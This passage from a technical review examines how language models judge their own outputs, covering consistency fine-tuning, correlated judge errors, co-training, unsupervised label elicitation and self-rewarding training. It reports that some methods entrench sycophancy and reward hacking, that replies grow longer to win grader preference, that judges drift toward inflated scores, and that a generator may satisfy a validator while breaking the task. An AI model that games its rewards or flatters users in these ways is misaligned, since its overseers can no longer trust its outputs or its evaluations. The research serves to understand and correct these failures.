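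Reasoning before giving a verdict helps a model most on problems it can work out. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason step by step, it chose its own wrong maths answer over a right one 19.3% of the time, down from 56.9%. On knowledge questions, the rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference above their control baseline, and increased it for Qwen models. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about the risk of its code. Reasoning seems to improve a model's understanding of the question more reliably than it removes the model's bias toward its own work.

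Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference, and Lu and colleagues got their largest gains with judges from another model family. But a different model can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

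Suppose a judge answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It misses an error only when it makes the same one. If the judge answers half of the questions that the generator got wrong incorrectly, and their wrong answers match at the average rate that Kim and colleagues found, it would miss 30% of the generator's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss 17%.

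Adding more judges brings diminishing returns for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and estimated that together they provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated judges gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

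With the same correlation $\rho$, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

Even a different kind of model may not be independent enough to catch a model's errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they reasoned at high effort. This could be because the models shared training data, or because the rubrics left out scoring conventions that all the judges needed.

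## Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

A developer without an answer key can still see where a model's generator and validator agree, and could train the model on those cases. The argument for doing so has three premises: that the generator and validator each do better than chance, that their errors are largely independent, and that what the model learns from the cases where they agree carries over to the cases where they disagree.

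Suppose two judges each answer 80% of true-or-false questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Of the answers they agree on, 64/68, or 94%, are right. If they instead make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and only 80% of their shared answers are right.

Most real pairs of judges fall between these extremes. If both have accuracy $a$ and both are wrong on a share $q$ of the questions, then

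$$\text{accuracy when they agree} = \frac{2a - 1 + q}{2a - 1 + 2q}$$

For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Both wrong | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

When judges share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. A high rate of agreement is therefore reassuring only if the judges agree because they are accurate.

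When two judges choose between two answers and each does worse than chance, their agreement makes an answer less likely to be correct. If each is right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are right only 31% of the time.

Errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both judges are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, where their errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but when they agree they are now right 89% of the time, and only 69% of the time on the hard questions. About two thirds of their agreements are on easy questions, where the model has the least to learn.

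### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998) studied a similar idea long before language models could judge their own answers. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, they wanted to identify university course pages on the web. Starting with 12 labelled pages, they trained one classifier on the words on each page and another on the words in links pointing to it. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers labelled the pages they were most confident about, and these joined the training data for both. The combined classifier's error rate was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on only the 12 labelled pages.

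Blum and Mitchell proved that this can work if the two views are independent given the true label $y$:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$$

In other words, once you know whether a page is a course page, the words on it tell you nothing more about the words in its links. If a classifier that uses the page's words labels examples for one that uses the links, its mistakes then act as random noise in those labels. This noise averages out over many examples, so the second classifier can become more accurate than the first. If both classifiers use the same words, the mistakes form a pattern that the second can learn.

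Independence would also let a developer estimate accuracy without knowing the correct answers. According to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester showed in 2001 that if the views are independent and each is enough to determine the label, the rate of disagreement between the learned classifiers is an upper bound on their error rate. Without independence, two classifiers could agree on everything and still often be wrong.

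Full independence is rare, and Blum and Mitchell wrote that their theorem could be seen as a reason to doubt that it holds. Weaker conditions can be enough. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) discusses proofs that rely on weak dependence or on "expansion", which roughly means that cases that can be settled from one view keep leading to cases that can't yet be settled from the other. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends Blum and Mitchell's bound to views that depend on each other.

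### One network queried twice

Li and colleagues compare the generator and validator to the two views in co-training, while noting that the generator and validator perform different tasks. But both use the same weights, and the validator's prompt contains the generator's answer. If the model learned a false claim in training, the generator may produce it and the validator may then mark it correct.

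On trivia questions, Alpaca-30B's generator was right 66.3% of the time and its validator 65.4%. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed on about 55% of the questions, but they agreed on 79.9%. The generator would also have been right 79% of the time when the two agreed and 51% when they didn't, but Li and colleagues found that consistent answers scored only about 10% higher than inconsistent ones. The comparison is imperfect because both options in a trivia item could be wrong, and because the validator's accuracy comes from a separate set of answers. Still, the two judgments seem to share many errors.

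*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) provides similar evidence by examining errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. As models grew, these errors stayed about as common or became more common, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Larger models may therefore be right more often when their judgments agree, but a growing share of their remaining errors will be ones that agreement can't reveal.

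### Consistency fine-tuning

Even when the generator and validator share errors, their agreement may be informative enough to train on. Li and colleagues tested this with consistency fine-tuning, which requires no labelled data. They collected Alpaca-30B's generator and validator responses on their six tasks, kept the consistent pairs, and trained the model to make both responses in each pair more probable. They then used the trained model to produce new pairs, fine-tuned the original model on the consistent ones, and repeated this for a third round.

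As a control, they also fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones. Training a model on its own outputs can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to agreement, for instance by making it better at following the task's format, so the control shows how much of the improvement comes from the filter.

| Average over six tasks | Original | Unfiltered control | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
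|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV-consistency (%) | 65.1 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Validator accuracy (%) | 79.9 | 81.1 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Generator score (%) | 63.9 | 64.2 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 73.9 |

The original model's consistency is higher here than the 59.9% in the benchmark results because two of the tasks used step-by-step prompts. The generator scores combine accuracy on three tasks with GPT-4's evaluations on the other three.

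The filter clearly helped. Unfiltered training, the control, barely changed the averages, while the first round of consistency fine-tuning raised the validator's accuracy by 7 points and the generator's score by 12. But the control had a larger effect on some tasks. On harmful questions, it raised the validator's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.4%, more than half of the gain that consistency fine-tuning eventually achieved.

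Consistency also rose on material outside the training data, from 65.9% to 87.1% for new writing styles and from 71.4% to 86.1% for a different set of trivia questions. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show that the answers became more accurate.

### When consistency rises and accuracy falls

After the first round, consistency kept rising but accuracy mostly did not. On arithmetic, consistency rose from 82.6% to 96.5% between rounds one and three, while the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 82.9%. The clearest case is plan arithmetic, in which the generator must change exactly one integer in an expression to make the expression equal a target. The last column below estimates how often the two judgments would agree if their errors were independent and the generator always missed the target when asked to miss it.

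| Plan arithmetic | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy | Actual consistency | Consistency with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 97.0% | 71.2% | 71% |
| Round 1 | 63.1% | 96.5% | 82.4% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 62.5% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 78% |
| Round 3 | 47.5% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 72% |

By the third round, the generator had lost most of its gains, but consistency was 25 points higher than it would have been if the generator and validator made independent errors. An accurate validator should have rejected most of the generator's failures, which would have lowered consistency.

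One possible explanation is that the validator learned to accept the generator's typical mistakes while remaining accurate on the test answers. Another is that the generator began changing more than one integer. The validator query checks only whether the expression equals the target, so it would approve an answer that broke this rule. Both judgments could then be right about the sum even though the generator failed the task. Under either explanation, the filter would keep bad answers and the next round would make them more common.

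### What the weaker side learns

If one judgment is much more accurate than the other, their agreement mostly reflects the more accurate one. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a validator 95%, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time. Training on these cases gives the generator much better examples than its own average output, but gives the validator almost nothing new. The first round on plan arithmetic fits this pattern, since the generator's accuracy rose by 19 points while the validator's fell slightly.

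Li and colleagues found the reverse on trivia and style transfer, where the validator improved but the generator did no better than the control. Both improved on arithmetic, harmful questions and prompt prioritization. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generator and validator having complementary strengths. The biggest gains were on prompt prioritization, where the generator's score rose from 41.8% to 77.7% in one round and the validator's accuracy from 81.7% to 91.6%.

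Results were mixed for the smaller Alpaca-7B, which they tested on two tasks:

| Alpaca-7B | Consistency | Validator accuracy | Generator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, original | 58.1% | 82.4% | 73.3% |
| Harmful questions, control | 57.6% | 89.9% | 75.7% |
| Harmful questions, consistency fine-tuning | 71.2% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Style transfer, original | 60.7% | 63.1% | 61.2% |
| Style transfer, control | 61.5% | 63.7% | 55.8% |
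| Style transfer, consistency fine-tuning | 82.2% | 75.4% | 59.8% |

Consistency rose on both tasks, but the validator did worse than the control on harmful questions, and the generator did slightly worse than the original model on style transfer. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's initial judgments were too inaccurate, so even the consistent pairs were low quality. This is plausible for style transfer, where the 30-billion-parameter model started with a much better generator and validator. It explains the harmful-questions result less well, because the two models started with similar scores on that task.

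Later methods can add protection against shared errors. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues combine agreement with correctness labels in FLORA.

### Finding labels that fit together

Agreement can also extend across a whole set of examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used this idea to label data without human judgments. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

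$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then labels one example at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. It can revisit earlier labels, so it can recover from a bad start.

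The penalty for contradictions matters because giving every example the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. Without the penalty, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies to user requests. A rule that A can't be better than B while B is better than A excludes this result. The rule still allows every label to be reversed, so the method relies on the pretrained model to favour the correct labels over the reversed ones.

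Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are the true answers. For the task of choosing replies, each label is one crowd worker's judgment, and the test used the majority view of four people.

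They also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that reward model to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

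Wen and colleagues stress that the method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When they defined better poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related theoretical result, that self-improvement by coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well.

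### How much of the gain comes from coherence

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on these datasets. Prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Such examples show a base model what the task is, though their labels carry no information about the answers. Reusing the model's predictions as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. A near match with true labels is therefore weaker evidence for ICM than it first appears.

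The simple unsupervised methods also fell behind true labels when given more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, true labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some dropped to near chance. The researchers suggest that a model learns new things in large training runs, whereas small ones mainly bring out what it can already do.

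They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. A developer without true labels wouldn't know when to stop. In the misconceptions test, the consistency rule used the true labels to decide which answers had to match, so one obvious answer could reveal the others.

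### Coherent but wrong

Labels can fit together well because they track something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods, though not ICM itself, on datasets with other features that labels could track. When a prompt stated that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

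The unsupervised methods also had difficulty detecting rare failures. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, none of these methods had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe command sequence above a random malicious one. Canavan and colleagues warn that the methods' errors could go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use them where they have no true labels to test against.

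Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which they measured by whether a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Only 25% of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. The researchers suggest that sycophantic answers are more stable because they follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms.

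In their control, which resembles Li and colleagues' unfiltered training, fine-tuning a model on one unfiltered answer per prompt reduced reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its answers raised it by 7.8. Using a separate reward model to select answers also increased sycophancy, so the problem is not limited to self-judgment. The effect was strong in base Llama models but close to zero in the versions trained to follow instructions.

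Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) still argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency, including agreement between generator and validator. They point out that some faults, such as changing an answer to suit the user, are visible only when you compare several responses. But they acknowledge that a model could become consistent by giving overly cautious answers that never contradict each other, so they recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

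Another approach is to make the two judgments less alike. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers across rephrased questions or takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. *Co-RL* (2026) has separately trained models, including some from different families, learn from each other's votes. Kim and colleagues found that different models also share errors, but *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that the errors a model repeats often differ from those of other models. Adding information from a second model's internal activations made these repeated errors much easier to detect.

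## Self-rewarding training and its two conflicting rewards

Consistency fine-tuning keeps only the cases in which a model's judgments agree with its answers. Self-rewarding training uses the judgments alone to label preference pairs for the next round. Training on these pairs also changes the model's implicit reward, which can rank replies differently from the model's explicit judgments.

### The original algorithm

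Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model evaluate replies that people had ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking. In each self-rewarding round, a separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts. The model in training then answered them, scored its own replies and learned from the resulting preference pairs through DPO.

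Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. They found that training on only the high-scoring replies, with no rejected replies for contrast, did not help. They used Claude 2 to compare saved versions of the model and decide when to stop training, so the loop was not entirely self-contained.

The win rates below show how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests.

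| Llama 2 70B | Human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average reply length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

A win rate of 20.4% was a good result in January 2024, when Claude 2 had 17.2%. Yuan and colleagues also compared replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and saw the same trend. Gains were smaller in maths, coding and reasoning, and accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

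The judge improved mostly because of human labels. Training on the judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds added only 3 points. This test used replies written by people, so it doesn't show whether the model became better at judging its own. The judge was also sensitive to its prompt. Before it was trained on the judging examples, a different prompt for scoring out of 5 gave only 26.6% agreement.

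### How the two rewards come apart

Suppose the judge scores reply A above reply B. DPO then makes A more probable relative to B than it was in the reference model, so the implicit reward favours A. But the preference pairs contain no examples of judging, so training affects the model's judgments only indirectly. When prompted to judge the two replies again, the trained model may score B higher.

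Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in Mistral-7B, an open model. They followed Yuan and colleagues' recipe for three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. After each round, they compared the two rewards on the pairs the model had just trained on and on new pairs.

| Round | Disagreement on trained pairs | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
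| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

These rates are close to chance. The result for trained pairs is more surprising, because DPO had just trained the model to favour the replies its previous version chose. The implicit reward on these pairs should therefore mostly match the old verdicts, so the new judge was reversing about half of them.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and started to correct its earlier mistakes, or may not have become as reliable as expected. Their other results support the second explanation. On RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B's judge was right only about 50% of the time. If a judge's verdicts are effectively random, they will conflict with the implicit reward on half of all pairs, however accurate the implicit reward is. The 50% conflict rate may therefore not apply to larger models with better judges, such as the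 one Yuan and colleagues trained.

### Longer replies and apparent gains

Judges tend to prefer longer replies. If a self-rewarding model has this bias, it will often choose the longer reply in a pair, and training will then make its replies longer. GPT-4 has a similar bias when it grades the trained model's replies, so the model's win rate can rise even if its replies are no better. AlpacaEval therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length.

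Zhou and colleagues tested self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B and on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| | Raw win rate | 6.35% | 7.33% | 7.58% | 7.22% |
| | Reply length | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 |
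| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| | Raw win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| | Reply length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

Mistral-7B gained about two points in the first round and then lost them. The instruct model's raw win rate rose by 12 points over three rounds, but its length-controlled rate rose by only half a point. After the first round, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Longer replies therefore explain most of the instruct model's apparent improvement.

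Longer replies probably also contributed to the original Llama 2 results. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates, and their model's replies more than doubled in length. They noted that length may have affected the comparison and that they had not studied whether reward hacking could occur.

### Training the two rewards to agree

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the conflict by training the two rewards to agree. For each pair of replies, let $P$ be the probability that the first is better according to the implicit reward, and $Q$ the probability according to the judge. They add a consistency loss:

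$$\mathbf{1}[P \text{ confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbf{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q) + H(P)\big)$$

A reward is "confident" if it gives either reply a probability above 70%. The bar marks a probability that training treats as a fixed target. The entropy $H$ is highest when a probability is 50%, so this term stops the two rewards from agreeing merely because both give every reply a probability near 50%.

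For example, if the implicit reward gives the first reply a probability of 80% and the judge gives it 60%, only the implicit reward is confident. Training then moves the judge towards the implicit reward without changing the implicit reward's probability. If both are confident but favour different replies, training moves each towards the other.

The method also applies DPO only to pairs on which the two rewards agree. It checks for agreement at every training step, so the labels come from the current model rather than the model at the start of the round. To reduce length bias, Zhou and colleagues subtract a length penalty from the rewards in later rounds.

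This worked much better than the other sources of labels they tried. All the results below are for Mistral-7B after three rounds:

| Source of the labels | Length-controlled win rate at the start | Length-controlled win rate at the end | Raw win rate at the end | Reply length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10.65% | 10.74% | 7.22% | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 14.15% | 11.43% | 1,390 |
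| Separate reward model | 10.18% | 15.91% | 10.68% | 1,291 |
| Judge and implicit reward, trained to agree | 10.81% | 24.92% | 23.85% | 1,941 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.06% to 35.02%. Its replies also grew from 1,576 to 2,161 characters, and Mistral-7B's replies doubled in length. Length can't easily explain the whole gain, since the length-controlled rate also rose. But GPT-4 was the grader, so the win rates measure its judgments rather than human preferences. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

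Surprisingly, the method also beat a separate reward model, Skywork, which is much better at ranking replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Skywork may be less accurate on Mistral's replies because it was trained on other data. Their method also had a length penalty and updated its labels during training, which favoured it in the comparison.

To see which parts mattered, they repeated the third round with one part removed at a time. The model started this round at 18.49%.

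| Version of the third round | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 24.92% |
| No consistency loss | 22.69% |
| No selection of agreed pairs during training | 22.43% |
| One judging prompt instead of several | 23.84% |
| No length penalty | 23.44% |
| No adaptive reference model | 23.58% |

The adaptive reference model helps the implicit reward give the same ranking whether it compares the policy with the original model or with the model from the start of the round. Every part seems to help, but some of these differences could be noise, because a win rate near 24% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The consistency loss and the selection of agreed pairs matter most. Without one of them, the model still gained about four points in this round.

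On RewardBench, the two rewards were also more accurate on pairs where they agreed than either was on its own. Some of this difference may be because agreed pairs are easier. With the instruct model, accuracy on agreed pairs rose from round to round under the new method but fell under ordinary self-rewarding training. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs for which a method gave no usable label, such as ties, so the methods' scores cover different pairs.

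The implicit reward is also an unreliable standard for correcting the judge. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that implicit rewards consistently did worse than separately trained reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) attributes this to implicit rewards relying on superficial cues in the wording. If both the judge and the implicit reward favour long replies, training them to agree could strengthen that bias, which is one reason the method needs a separate length penalty.

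### Inconsistent reward models in ordinary RLHF

Separately trained reward models can also be inconsistent, and this can affect the models trained with them. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for consistency using pairs of similar questions with different answers. In one pair, the questions are what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. A consistent reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory" for the RAM question. It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher for the RAM question than for the ROM question.

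Reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right answer for a question 53.6% of the time and the right question for an answer 49.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. People scored about 82% on both tasks. The same reward models were 75.6% accurate on ordinary comparisons between replies, so the usual test did not reveal the problem.

Shen and colleagues then trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had also learned from such pairs of questions. Human raters compared the two policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange. They preferred the second policy, whose reward model was more consistent, 42.2% of the time and the first 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but factual accuracy barely changed (49.1% and 50.0%).

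This is stronger evidence that inconsistency harms a policy, because people did the grading. But the more consistent reward model had learned from correctly matched questions and answers, which gave it extra information about which answers were right. The result does not show that making a model agree with itself would help as much without that information.

### Training the judge

If ordinary self-rewarding training improves the judge only indirectly, another option is to train the judge directly too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the same model writes replies, judges them and then judges its own judgments. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven replies and scored each one 11 times. The researchers took the reply whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that reply in pairs. They used the best and worst judgments as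 a preference pair to train the judge.

They also controlled length by choosing the shortest reply among those scoring near the top and rejecting the longest among those near the bottom. After four rounds, the average length was 2,003 characters, up from 1,943.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. Without training the judge, self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%. Controlling length therefore let even ordinary self-rewarding training make large gains that longer replies don't explain.

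The evidence that the judge itself improved much is weaker. The researchers measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the judge's choice of the best and worst replies, which form the training pairs. After two rounds, agreement was 61.6% with judge training and 54.9% without it, but after four rounds it was 64.5% with judge training and 64.4% without it. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gains did not last.

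Judging the judgments also introduced a bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, which left less room to distinguish good replies from better ones. The judge partly offset this by giving fractional scores such as 4.75, although it was instructed to use whole points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

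### Keeping the signal stable between rounds

A model's rankings can also change from one round to the next. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses these changes to estimate how far to trust the labels. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five replies to every prompt by implicit reward. The method calculates $C$, the share of reply pairs that both models put in the same order, and averages it over all prompts. If the models agree on 8 of the 10 pairs for a prompt, $C$ for that prompt is 0.8.

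Training then minimises

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})$$

When $C$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When $C$ is 0.5, the loss does not train the model to prefer either reply. Since $C$ is an average, the method gives all the labels in a round the same weight, including those for pairs on which the models disagree.

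Wang, He and colleagues tested the method on five sets of science, common-sense and maths questions with known answers, so no language model had to grade the results. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, fixed weight instead of $C$ | 49.4% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
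| Llama-2, external rewards | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, fixed weight instead of $C$ | 80.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, external rewards | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

CREAM prevented Llama-2's accuracy from collapsing, but a fixed weight did nearly as well. For this model, most of the benefit seems to come from trusting the labels less, and measuring their stability adds little. Measuring stability helped Llama-3 more. Llama-2 could have improved far more with better labels, since the external reward model, with help from the correct answers, raised its accuracy by 10 points.

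The "ordinary" self-rewarding method in these tests used the implicit reward. Prompting the model to judge worked even worse, and performance fell from the first round. With CREAM, successive versions of Llama-3 agreed on the ranking of 92% of pairs by the last round, compared with 46% under the ordinary method. But at most about 70% of CREAM's labels were correct.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds of self-rewarding training can overcome a weak starting model. Their proof uses the log-probability of an answer as the reward, so it does not cover rewards obtained by prompting the model to judge the answer.

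Even accurate labels become less useful when the replies are too similar. As a model improves, its worst replies improve too, so DPO has less contrast to train on. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected replies during self-rewarding training of Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds.

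To address this, they took the rejected reply from the original model whenever that model's worst reply scored lower than the current model's worst. They then trained a temporary next version of the model on these pairs and used its best reply as the chosen one if it scored higher. Each round needed two training runs, so they compared two rounds of their method with four ordinary rounds.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate at the start | Best with ordinary self-rewarding | Best with replies from past and future models |
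|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

Most of the improvement came from using old replies as the rejected ones. With that change alone, Llama-3.1-8B reached 25.7%.

Ordinary self-rewarding doubled Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate here but gave no lasting gain in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies used different training data, numbers of replies and graders, so it is hard to say why their results differ. But the improvement here shows that self-rewarding training can work with a model of this size, even with a prompted judge.

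### Whether the judge should change

Yuan and colleagues let the judge change so that it could improve along with the policy. Later researchers disagree on whether this is worthwhile. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts its judge in each round to the latest model's replies. The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain in chat. This judge was accurate from the start, unlike the one in Mistral-7B.

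*EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and trains a model to write the judge's criteria. That model earns a reward when its criteria help the judge rank pairs of the policy's replies correctly. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) has one 8-billion-parameter model write both the replies and the criteria, while a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model does the scoring. In these methods, the criteria can change as the policy improves while the judge's weights stay fixed.

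Evidence is also mixed on whether a model should be its own judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues got better results with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge than with self-judgment, but a 6-billion-parameter outside judge did about as well as self-judgment. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with its own judgments did nearly as well as when it was trained with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. Its tests covered medicine, science and research questions.

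Researchers now also use self-rewarding as a baseline for newer methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the approach from Yuan and colleagues by using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge outputs "Yes" and 0 otherwise. Freezing the judge keeps its verdicts from drifting during training, but also prevents it from learning to recognise new kinds of mistakes the policy starts to make.

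## Reinforcement learning against the model's own verdict

Self-rewarding loops like the one from Yuan and colleagues collect a batch of preferences, train on it, and repeat a few times. Reinforcement learning can instead query the validator at every training step, and over many steps this becomes a search for the answers the validator scores highest. Those answers can be wrong even if the validator is very accurate on the model's ordinary outputs.

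### How an accurate validator fails under search

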